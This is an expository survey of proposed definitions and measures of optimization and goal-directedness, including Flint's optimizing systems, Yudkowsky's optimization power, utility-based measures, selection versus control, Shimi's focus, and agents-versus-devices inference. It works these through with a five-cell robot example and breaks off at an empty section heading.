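| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | A disturbance it recovers from | One it does not |
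|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | A push up the slope | Reshaping the ball into a cube |
| Tree in a sealed plot | Any arrangement with a living tree, even a seed | Tree at its full size | Cutting it down at the trunk | A fire that kills the roots |
| People building a house | Living builders with usable materials | A house that matches the blueprint | Moving the materials about | Destroying the materials |
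| Robot on five cells | Robot in any cell | Robot in cell 5 | Carrying it back to cell 2 | Cutting a wire |

Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball makes them all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite isn't one either, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push.

The fourth feature adds less than it seems to. If what happens next depends only on the present configuration, carrying the robot from cell 4 to cell 2 has the same effect as starting it in cell 2, so recovery follows from the width of the basin. Disturbances are still useful for exploring how wide the basin is, and in which directions. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems already call such a target set an "attractor", as Flint acknowledges.

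Moving the clip machine is a disturbance of this kind. Earlier, it distinguished a robot that pursues clips from one that always moves right. If a configuration records both the robot's cell and the machine's, there are 25 configurations. The robot that pursues clips ends up at the machine from all 25, while the robot that always moves right does so only from the five in which the machine is in cell 5. The robot that always moves right is still an optimizing system, because it ends up in cell 5 wherever the machine is, but it has a different target.

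Flint calls this property robustness. A system is more robust if we can disturb it in more independent ways, and by larger amounts, without changing where it is heading. If we add a robot to get the ball to the bottom of the valley, the ball can get past a barrier that would have stopped it before. But the robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it.

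Some bit flips would instead send the ball to the top of the valley. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change leaves it just as good at optimizing but gives it a different target. No microscopic change would give a ball on its own a different target. A tree is an intermediate case, since giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

The third property is duality, or how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality. Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide in this way. Its DNA is one candidate for the part that optimizes, but DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that feed the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't a part of the system that drives this tree's growth. Flint also concludes that most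 optimizing systems, like trees, have no central mind with intentions.

### How small the target must be

A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they have far fewer possible positions than outside. Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions of optimization would therefore count the cap as an optimizer. Flint excludes the cap because nothing brings a molecule back if it gets out, so the basin and the target are the same set of arrangements, those with all the water inside.

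This answer seems to depend on how we draw the basin, since we could have included arrangements with some of the water outside. An ordinary cap would still fail, because it doesn't collect that water. But a cap that let molecules in and never out would pass, because it would slowly gather all the water in a sealed room. Both results seem right, so a sensible rule is to start with a basin larger than the target and check whether the system moves from the rest of the basin into the target.

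The rule still sets no minimum difference in size. The robot that moves right also goes from five cells to the set {2, 3, 4, 5}, which is hardly a target. We can make this a matter of degree by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two sizes. Narrowing five cells to one gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, while narrowing five to four gives only 0.32. But the result then depends on what we include in a configuration. If the robot has a ten-bit memory register that it resets to zero at each step, there are 5 × 1,024 starting configurations and still one target, which gives 12.32 bits. The extra ten bits come from clearing the register, which has nothing to do with finding cell 5.

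Flint argues that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. Closed systems tend towards disorder, so maximum entropy could be treated as the universe's target, but nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, which makes the target almost as large as the basin. An optimizing system's strength depends on how much it narrows the possibilities, not on how reliably it reaches its target. Death is also a large target, because the atoms of a tree can form dead matter in vastly more ways than they can form a tree.

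The tree in its sealed plot will die too, once its source of energy runs out. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only where the system tends up to some time T. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, concludes more generally that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's trajectory.

The choice of what to include in the system also matters. A satellite in a low orbit loses speed to the thin upper atmosphere, so from many different orbits it ends up as wreckage on the ground. With that end state as the target, the satellite is an optimizing system and a thruster that lifts it back up is a disturbance, but if the target is the orbit, the thruster is part of the system and the drag is the disturbance.

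Even with these details settled, the definition is broad enough to include an epidemic, or a black hole that swallows the stars around it. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers, but considers agents the more interesting class. An agent can typically reach its goal in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, so it has to learn, and the definition doesn't require learning. This seriously limits the definition's use for picking out dangerous machines, but it doesn't refute Flint, who claims only that optimizing systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents.

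### Algorithms on a computer

The word "optimization" usually refers to algorithms, so a physical definition ought to cover them. Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

which moves x down the slope of the function (x² − 2)². From a guess of 1, the next guess is 1.004. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the later steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

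The basin for this program is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the variable can hold. A starting guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 never changes, and a guess above about 22.4 grows without limit. From any guess between 0 and about 15.8, the program converges to 1.414 as described.

The system here is the physical computer, and the target set contains the arrangements of its atoms in which certain memory cells hold the answer. Flint insists on this because the guess cannot change itself, and an analysis of the guess alone would leave out the machinery that changes it.

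Some algorithms fit the definition less well. A program could find the minimum of (x² − 2)² in one step by solving algebraically for where the slope is zero. It has no running guess to disturb, and it need not pass through better and better answers. The computer still goes from many initial states to one with the answer in memory, which could be counted as optimization. But by these standards, a program that repeatedly sets a 64-bit variable to zero is an excellent optimizing system, because it takes 2⁶⁴ starting values to a single one and recovers from any change to the variable. The definition measures how dependably a system reaches an outcome, but it doesn't measure how hard the outcome was to find.

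### Optimization in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines some of these ideas precisely in Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to calculate. It consists of an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules do not mark out any pattern of live cells as an agent.

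A few well-known patterns match Flint's examples. A block is a square of four live cells that never changes by itself. It resembles the bottle cap because it merely persists, and a live cell placed beside it can destroy it. A glider travels diagonally across the grid and, like the satellite, does not return to its old path after a collision. An eater can absorb gliders that arrive along certain paths and then regain its shape. It resembles the ball in the valley because many starting boards lead to the same final board, which contains only the eater.

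To examine what a pattern p would do elsewhere, the study inserts it into a context c, which is a whole board. A mask m marks the cells that p will occupy. The combined board copies p wherever m is true and c everywhere else. A property P is a set of boards. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the combined board evolves into a member of P at some step.

The contexts take the place of disturbances. For example, a glider that will hit the pattern in a hundred steps is already on the starting board, so no outside intervention is needed. The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. Alternatively, fixing the contexts and finding the smallest property for which p is robust gives a candidate for what the pattern is "aiming" at.

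This again requires a measure of size. The study considers counting the boards in a set, counting live cells, and using the length of the shortest description, but settles on none of them. This problem affected which systems the study counted as optimizing. An early version included the empty board, because it recovers when someone adds a few live cells that soon die out. The entry was removed because every finite pattern would also have counted, since each recovers from such additions if they are far enough away.

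A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within the same contexts. A glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can hit any quarter of the board if we rotate it. A pattern that works as a computer can produce different outputs if we change its input.

The second example suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change to the input redirects the computer, a stray glider that makes the same change will too. A robot with a switch that selects cell 1 or cell 5 has the same weakness, because a knock can flip the switch. The study leaves open how general this trade-off is.

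### Orderings in place of target sets

A robot that makes as many clips as possible has no target configuration, just as it had no goal state. Setting a threshold number of clips as the target would ignore speed. A robot that makes one clip a step and a robot that makes one clip a year will both eventually pass every threshold, so they have the same targets and the same basins. Flint notes that a person trying to make money also has no fixed point to converge on, because there is no upper limit.

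The natural remedy is to rank the states. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. The ordering must be complete and transitive, though it may contain ties. A target set is the special case with only two ranks. For the robot, a state consists of its cell and the number of clips made so far, and states with more clips rank higher.

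The robot makes no clips on the way from cell 3 to cell 5, so its rank stays the same. It's better to keep the ordering and require the rank to rise over the whole run instead of at every step. Changing the ordering to reward being close to the machine would mix up what is good with what leads to it.

Orderings again risk making goals trivial, since almost any trajectory goes up if we rank states by when they occurred. Flint's disturbances help if we fix the ordering in advance and require the system to climb it from many starting points and to resume climbing after a push. A rock that stays wherever we put it does not climb any ordering. However, a rusting nail climbs the ordering "more rust is higher" wherever we put it, so we still have to judge which orderings matter.

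An ordering also does not measure how strongly a system is optimizing. One robot may make a clip at every step and another at every tenth step, and both trajectories go up the ordering. Comparing how far up they get in a given time would require a distance between ranks, which the ordering does not define. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, says that such comparisons typically need more structure, such as probabilities or utilities.

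### Measuring optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to use probabilities in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take an ordering of the outcomes and a baseline, which gives each outcome's probability if no optimization takes place. The optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Each extra bit means that an outcome at least as good would be half as likely without optimization. Suppose that without optimization the robot is equally likely to end in any of the five cells, and higher-numbered cells are better. The probability of ending in cell 5 is 1/5, so ending there counts as 2.32 bits. The probability of ending in cell 4 or better is 2/5, so ending in cell 4 counts as 1.32 bits. Cells 3, 2 and 1 count as 0.74, 0.32 and 0 bits.

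The measure also works for clips. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and runs for seven steps, as before, and the baseline is a robot that picks each of its six moves at random. The robot can make at most five clips, which requires moving right twice and then avoiding a left move on the other four moves. The baseline does this with probability (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = 16/729, so five clips score 5.51 bits. It makes four or more clips with probability 52/729, so four clips score 3.81 bits. The calculation uses only the ordering and the baseline, so it needs no target set or final configuration.

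Yudkowsky scores the outcome, while Flint examines whether the system recovers from disturbances. A robot that stumbles into cell 5 by luck gets the full 2.32 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, though it would not go back if we moved it. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley recovers from many pushes, but it gets zero bits if the baseline includes gravity and the shape of the valley. Yudkowsky accepts this dependence on the baseline. In his account, the number measures how surprising an outcome would be without an optimizer, and a surprising outcome is evidence that there is one.

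### When the size of a preference should count

An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Suppose an agent gets the second best of three outcomes. This seems a greater achievement if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the optimization power is the same in both cases. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a measure that takes utilities into account.

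The baseline distribution over outcomes is p, the distribution when the optimizer acts is q, the utility function is u, and E denotes an average. Suppose the five cells have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline makes them equally likely, and the robot is certain to end in cell 4, which has utility 3. The expected utility then rises from 2 to 3.

| Measure | Formula | Value for cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
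| Yudkowsky's | −log₂ of the baseline probability of doing at least as well, averaged over q | 1.32 bits |
| Weighted by utility | −log₂ of the share of baseline utility, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good, averaged over q | 0.51 bits |
| Adapted from Alex Altair | (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / \|E_p[u]\| | 0.5 |
| Scott Garrabrant's | Smallest divergence D(p‖r) for any distribution r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u] | 0.40 bits |

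In the second measure, each outcome contributes its baseline probability times the amount by which its utility exceeds the worst outcome's. The five contributions total (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2. Cells 4 and 5 contribute (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, or 70 per cent of the total, so the measure equals −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.51.

The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. Adding "the factory burns down" to the list, with a utility of −100 and a probability of zero, makes the contributions of the five cells almost equal and raises the value for cell 4 to 1.30 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that a sufficiently bad outcome can make the measure arbitrarily small, but with their formula the value rises towards Yudkowsky's. Their objection still holds, because a fire that has no chance of happening should not change how much the robot has achieved.

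The third measure comes from Altair's 2012 proposal for a system that changes continuously over time. Altair wanted optimization to be positive exactly when expected utility is rising, and a constant positive amount of it to make expected utility grow exponentially. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its current value meets both conditions as long as expected utility is positive. But the result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 10 to every utility changes no preferences, yet it lowers the robot's score from 0.5 to 1/12.

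Garrabrant's measure starts with how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anyone wants. The optimization is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the baseline and the closest distribution that is at least as good as the one achieved. Disturbance beyond this minimum does not count as optimization. In the example, the closest distribution with an expected utility of 3 puts a probability of about 0.52 on cell 5, 0.20 on cell 4, and smaller probabilities on the other cells.

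The measured amount of optimization depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put the baseline first, which makes reaching cell 5 for certain count as infinite optimization because every other cell then has zero probability. The reverse order gives 2.32 bits. When an action makes things worse, a second term gives a negative score equal in size to the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the baseline.

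One can also turn utilities into bits by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility then means minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe what happened, using a code designed for those probabilities. But these bits are only relabelled units of utility, so multiplying all utilities by ten would multiply the number of bits by ten.

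### Why the desired properties conflict

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list the properties they would like a measure to have:

1. Small changes in p, q or u change it only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change it.
3. Adding a constant to every utility does not change it.
4. It is zero when the expected utility is the same under q as under p.
5. It is higher when the expected utility under q is higher.
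6. If a coin toss decides between two actions, its value is the average of their two values.
7. It is interesting and not weird.

The seventh is informal. A measure is weird if it depends on things like the imaginary fire, and interesting if we might learn something from it that would be hard to see from the utility function itself, as we do about probabilities from Shannon's measure of information.

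Yudkowsky's measure violates the first, fourth and fifth properties. If the robot changes nothing and still ends in each cell with a probability of 1/5, it gets 0.94 bits on average, when it should get none. A robot that ends in cell 5 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise in cell 1 has an expected utility of 2.4 and gets 1.39 bits. A robot that always ends in cell 4 has a higher utility, 3, but gets only 1.32 bits. The utility-weighted measure violates the same three properties. The version of Altair's measure violates the third, and Garrabrant's violates the sixth.

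The first six properties are compatible, but they leave very little choice:

1. By property 6, the measure is an average over q of some score s(x) for each outcome.
2. By property 5, averages of s rank distributions exactly as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that s(x) = au(x) + b for some positive a.
3. By property 4, the baseline's average score is zero, so b = −aE_p[u].

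The measure must therefore be a(E_q[u] − E_p[u]), the gain in expected utility multiplied by a scale factor a. Properties 2 and 3 require a to adjust when somebody rewrites the utilities. For example, dividing the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst cells gives the robot a score of 1/4.

This is expected utility again, so it seems to fail the seventh property. The argument is not a strict proof of impossibility, because *a* can depend on *p* and *u* in complicated ways. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel claim only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure has all seven properties. Dividing by the standard deviation of the baseline utilities would give 0.71, which at least gives some indication of how unusual the gain is.

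Their main fallback is to give up the sixth property and use Garrabrant's measure, which gives the amount of optimization in a whole distribution of outcomes but does not divide the total among them. More radically, they consider that the utility function may already measure what we want, or that optimization may concern orderings rather than utilities, as Altair has argued. An agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but a ball rolling downhill makes no such choices. They suggest that future work might look at sequences, where the optimization in two independent events should presumably add up.

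The fifth property is also open to doubt. Someone who wants a high income may earn more from a dull job than from an armed robbery. Under property 5, the job then counts as more optimization, even though getting away with the robbery is harder. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the measure is for. If it should reflect how hard a result was to achieve, Yudkowsky's approach of measuring improbability fits better.

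### The baseline problem

All these measures need to know what would have happened without optimization. For the robot that makes five clips in seven steps, the answer depends on what we imagine in its place:

| Baseline | Probability of five clips | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that always moves right | 1 | 0 bits |
| A robot that moves at random | 16/729 | 5.51 bits |
| No robot | 0 | Infinite |

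*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests comparing an agent with a fixed reference agent, such as one that always takes a "null" action and lets the environment run its course. For the robot, the null action is presumably to stay put. But if the robot starts in cell 5, staying put makes as many clips as possible, so even a perfect clip-maker would get no credit.

Each choice of baseline also depends on knowing which part of the system is the robot, because we have to remove the robot or randomize its moves while leaving the machine and the walls as they are. We cannot do this if we don't yet know where the optimizer is. An observer's ordinary expectations don't give a useful baseline either, because someone who knows the robot well expects it to reach cell 5. They would have to forget how competent the robot is while remembering everything else. The measure is therefore better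 for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

We can replace the imagined comparison with an experiment. To measure a robot that tidies rooms, we can prepare many identical untidy rooms, leave the robot out, and see how often they end up tidy. If this happens once in 2,048 trials, tidying a room counts as 11 bits of optimization. This answers the objection that optimization would vanish for an observer who knew everything, because we are comparing two set-ups, not two states of knowledge. But we still have to know that the robot is the thing to leave out.

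This kind of comparison gives absurd results when it leaves out the wrong thing. Filan observed that a person without a working liver would soon stop earning money, so the liver seems to be an optimizer with the goal of making money. Flint declines to ask which part is responsible. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, the liver is one of many parts it needs, and there may be no further fact about which part does the optimizing. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

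This definition doesn't require us to find an optimizer, but it still requires a baseline. When we compared the size of the target with the size of the basin, our baseline treated all configurations as equally likely, and adding a memory register changed the result by ten bits.

### Selection and control

The baseline is easier to define in some cases than in others. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as a typical search algorithm, can try any of the available options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by the one it finally returns. A control process takes a single path through the world, and every step counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer towards its target and cannot start again. He contrasts it with a device that can teleport you to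 any point in space and back, which you could use to look for the target by trying one place after another.

In a selection process, the alternatives are explicit. Suppose a program searches through the robot's 243 deterministic stationary policies in a simulator. Eighteen of them make five clips in seven steps from cell 3. A policy drawn at random would do so with probability 18/243, so finding one counts as 3.75 bits of optimization.

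For a control process, the alternatives never happened, so someone has to choose them. For a robot that has just made five clips on the real line, a baseline of moving at random at every step gave 5.51 bits, while a baseline of following one randomly chosen policy throughout gives 3.75 bits, and neither baseline is more correct. Demski adds that a controller need not contain an explicit utility function, so the observer may have to supply the ordering as well as the baseline.

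Demski was responding to a proposal to call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. This criterion excludes bottle caps, as intended, but also thermostats and plants. A plant achieves complicated results in varied surroundings without any apparent search, and Demski thinks systems begin to resemble agents before explicit search appears.

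The distinction between selection and control is hard to define. Perfect feedback on each option does not define selection, because many search algorithms have only noisy feedback, and a thermostat could measure the temperature exactly and still be a controller. Control also can't be defined by earlier choices affecting later options. A gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but still has a control problem because each bad choice costs money. Demski's best candidate is that only the final result matters in selection, while results along the way matter in control. Evolution is a counterexample, since it is clearly selection but never reaches a final result.

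The two kinds of process also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller, because it plays each game once and cannot take back a move, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Natural selection produced animals that control their own movements. Demski therefore suggests that selection and control may be more ways of analysing a system than types of system. We treat a chess program as a controller when we judge its play in a match, and as a selection process when we judge how well its search finds moves that its own evaluation rates highly.

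The two judgements can differ. Suppose the robot plans its route by searching through policies on an internal map, and the map wrongly shows the clip machine in cell 1. The search may find the best policy for that map every time, which makes the robot a perfect selector, but the robot then goes to cell 1 and makes no clips.

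## Score the attempt separately from the success

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero. In *Focus*, Shimi uses this example to argue against a common reading of Dennett's intentional stance, on which saying that a system has a goal means predicting that it will achieve it. On that reading, AlphaGo has the goal of winning against most opponents but not against AlphaZero. Yet AlphaGo chooses its moves the same way against both, and assuming that it is trying to win still helps predict its moves against AlphaZero. Similarly, the route of the robot with the faulty map makes sense as an attempt to make clips.

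A score for the attempt has to depend on something other than the result. One approach measures how close a policy is to the policies that training towards the goal would produce. Another measures how much better the goal explains the behaviour than a rival explanation does.

### Distance from a trained policy

Shimi's focus score takes the first approach. For a system and a goal in the form of a set of states:

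1. Give a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning on this reward can produce, including those from the middle of training.
3. Measure the distance from the system's policy to this collection. For deterministic policies, this can be the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. For random policies, it can be based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
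4. Make the system's focus on the goal inversely proportional to the distance.

The second step separates trying from succeeding. Suppose the robot moves right in every cell except cell 3, where it stays. If it starts in cell 3, it never makes a clip. But it acts the same as a fully trained clip-maker in four of the five cells. A half-trained robot could have exactly this gap, and if so, the distance is zero.

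The same step causes most of the difficulties. Any policy can be the starting point for training, so a learner that stops before its first update produces that policy unchanged. Every policy would then be in the collection and have maximal focus on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of each state or state-action pair at least once. Joe Collman replied that a Go program that had visited every position would be extremely capable, so the requirement would bring competence back into the definition. He added that if indirect updates count, a program could meet the requirement without learning much.

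Rohin Shah objected that requiring experience of every state penalizes reasonable ignorance. Someone who wants to eat sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it very bitter. A policy trained on every state would have learned to avoid that fruit, so the person who tries it appears less focused on sweetness. Shimi accepted this objection to the requirement, but thought the person's focus could still be high if such experiments were rare.

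The choice of learning algorithm is also a problem. Shimi considered using only SARSA, which in its simplest form keeps a table of values for each action in each state. Experience in one state doesn't change the values for other states, so the algorithm doesn't generalize, and Shah regards generalization as a key feature of goal-directedness. Allowing every learning algorithm is no better, because for any policy there is an algorithm that outputs that policy whenever the goal is G and learns normally otherwise.

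Michele Campolo's example concerns the distance itself. In a chain of N states, one action leads to the next state and the other leads back to the start. One agent gets a reward only in state k, and another only in state k + 1. The first should advance to state k and then go back, while the second should go one state further before going back. Their policies need to differ only in state k, so the share of states where they disagree approaches zero as N grows. Each agent then has nearly full focus on the other's goal.

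Behaviour can distinguish the two goals, though Shimi took their close scores to mean that it might not. If k is 3, the first agent turns back at every third step and never enters the state the second agent wants. The scores are close because the distance gives every state equal weight, including the many states neither agent visits.

To correct for trivial goals, Shimi proposed giving less weight to larger sets of states. Collman worried that a system that only ever fetches bananas could be credited with a goal of the form "A or B", such as fetching bananas or winning at chess. He proposed letting the goal assign a set of states to each environment and scoring the system on the environment where it does worst. The environments could include one with no bananas and a chessboard one move from checkmate, where a system with the "A or B" goal would make the move.

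The first step in extending focus from sets of states to general rewards is easy, because training can use any reward. The later steps are harder because every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, and so has maximal focus on it, and a general reward can't be discounted by its number of states. A reward that depends on history also requires a comparison over pairs of a state and a memory.

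### Four scores in place of one

In 2021, Shimi revised the proposal so that a goal assigns a set of states to each environment. For the robot, "the cell with the clip machine" is one goal across five layouts, even though the cell differs in each. The revision excludes any goal whose shortest description is at least as long as the system's own program, which rules out goals defined by running the program and listing where the system ends up. Each remaining goal gets four scores.

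| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 1 minus the reciprocal of the length of the goal's shortest description | A goal of 5 bits scores 0.8 |
| Generalization | Share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, averaged over environments, minus a correction for triviality | "Always move right" gets 0.6 before the correction |
| Efficiency | Fewest steps needed divided by steps taken, averaged over successful runs | Taking three steps from cell 3 to cell 5 scores 2/3 |
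| Explanation | How closely the system's actions match those that a policy trained on the goal would value most | Discussed below |

The figure of 0.6 comes from 25 combinations of starting cell and machine position. The robot that always moves right reaches the machine in the 15 combinations where it starts in the machine's cell or to the left of it. The score counts every arrival, although the robot stays at the machine only when the machine is in cell 5.

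The correction for triviality is the reciprocal of the time a randomly moving system takes to reach a threshold probability of being in a goal state, so it is largest for goals that are easy to reach by accident. If the goal is the set of all five cells, that probability is 100 per cent from the start. Counting this as a time of 1 gives a correction of 1, which cancels the perfect score. If the goal is a single cell and the threshold is one half, a randomly moving robot that starts elsewhere never reaches the threshold, so the correction is zero. Shimi did not know how to choose the threshold.

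The explanation score still allows for imperfect attempts, because its reference policy need not be optimal. The policy must, however, do better than random behaviour by some factor, which Shimi also left unspecified. The result is compared with the best prediction from a short program that doesn't mention goals. For the robot that always moves right, the program "right" predicts every action, so no goal can predict them better.

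John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that formulas like these are only proxies for the ideas behind them. If several formulas seem equally plausible but give different answers, at least one must be wrong, and choosing one arbitrarily does not tell us which. His example was the explanation score, which at each step subtracts the value of the action taken from the value of the best action, then divides the result by the value of the best action. Adding a constant to every value changes the score, even though the goal still favours the same actions.

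The revision trains the reference policy with a reward of −1 for each step outside the goal. From cell 3, moving right towards cell 5 then has a value of −2, and wasting a step has a value of −3. The formula gives

(−2 − (−3)) / (−2) = −0.5.

Adding 10 to both values gives (8 − 7)/8 = 0.125, and adding 100 gives about 0.01. The same mistake gets three different scores, one with the opposite sign.

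Wentworth expected such measures to fail under optimization, because a designer could get a good score by adding a large constant. He also objected to calling the scores "sufficient statistics", because using that term in statistics requires an argument that no other information is relevant, and Shimi had not given one. After a private conversation, Shimi agreed. He compared his requirements to a set of equations with many solutions, and set out to find arguments that would leave only one.

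The revision is also harder to extend to general utilities than focus is. Generalization and efficiency both require a goal that the system can reach, and a robot that should make as many clips as possible never reaches one. One could instead score the robot by the share of the best possible return it achieves. That share depends on where the utility scale's zero is set, so Wentworth's problem would then affect two more of the scores.

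### Agents and devices

Probabilities avoid some of this arbitrariness by putting two explanations of the same behaviour on a common scale. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses them to formalize Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances. It describes a device by a rule that maps past observations and actions to probabilities for the next action, and an agent by the utility function it optimizes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than its list of weights.

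Let D be the average probability that the possible devices give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each device was at the start, and let A be the same average for the possible agents. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Each agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly takes another action with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance how competent the agent is.

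Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could react to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each run's probability under each explanation, so a lower number is better.

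| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The route to the blue balloon most clearly shows why the attempt should be scored separately from the success. The system takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, but a device producing that route would be even harder to describe. For the run with a change of target, the agent model allows goals to switch occasionally. Without this allowance, its figure would be 92.1, and the system would count as a device. Neither explanation predicts the random run well, but the method has no third option, so it gives the run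 a 92 per cent probability of being a device.

The verdict also depends on which devices are on the list. Suppose the five-cell robot is broken and sits in cell 3 for 100 steps. Each cell is a possible goal with a weight of 1/5, and the goal of being in cell 3 predicts every step. After averaging over ε, the agent explanation gives the run a probability of about 1/(5 × 101). A device in the style of the experiment starts with equal probabilities for the three actions in cell 3, so it gives the run a probability of 2/(101 × 102). The odds that the broken robot is an agent are therefore 10.2 to 1, or a probability of 91 per cent. If we add the device "never move" to the list with a weight of one tenth, that probability falls to about 2 per cent.

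In principle, the method covers any utility function on histories, including Shah's function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does, so long functions need lower weights than short ones. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that halve with each extra bit of description, for devices as well as for utility functions. But one possible device is an interpreter that plans for whatever utility function it contains, so it can imitate any agent. The agent explanation can therefore never beat the device explanation by more than a margin set by the length of the interpreter's description. Penalizing devices for computation time weakens this limit, but the agent explanation isn't penalized for the computation its planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. This may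 give sensible results, but the factor of two does not follow from the definition of an agent.

### Goals behind failed plans

A fixed error rate is a poor model of many failures. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze with gems behind locked doors. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. A person watching can still tell which gem it was after, but some earlier methods for recognizing plans can't, because they assume that the goal is always achievable.

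The alternative is to model agents as planners that plan only a limited distance ahead. The agent searches for a route until it reaches a random limit on the number of states it considers, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. In one version, the agent decides after each state whether to continue, and the search ends the second time it decides to stop. If the probability of continuing is 0.9 each time, the agent considers 18 states on average.

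The search is also imperfect. It explores each possible next state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost, and γ here controls the noise. For the robot in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal, f is 2 for moving right, 3 for staying and 4 for moving left. With γ = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To infer the goal, the observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and extends any plan that has run out, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance. When the agent ignores the door to the red gem, the blue gem becomes more likely to be its goal, even if the agent later gets stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a standard Bayesian method for inferring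 rewards, and often needed far less computation.

In a comment on *Focus*, Zhi-Xuan pointed out that this model separates competence from effort. Competence depends on how good the agent's estimates of the remaining cost are, and effort depends on how long it searches. A poor estimator that searches for a long time can reach the same answer as a good estimator that hardly searches. *Focus* combines both in a single distance.

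A goal can be a fact that should become true, such as having the blue gem, or a numerical reward, so the method isn't limited to sets of states. This generality makes planning harder, because the planner needs a useful estimate of how far each state is from success. That estimate is straightforward for a gem but harder to define for making as many clips as possible. The observer also needs a list of possible goals or a way to generate them. In *Block Words*, a task described in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When it puts "i" on "n", the observer proposes "pink" as a goal and then tests it against later moves.

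Neither method allows for a system with no goal. The probabilities of the goals add up to 1, so both methods would assign a most likely goal even to a rock. These planning models would work best for deciding whether a system is goal-directed if they were used as the agent side of the comparison with devices.

### Bits that contribute to a goal

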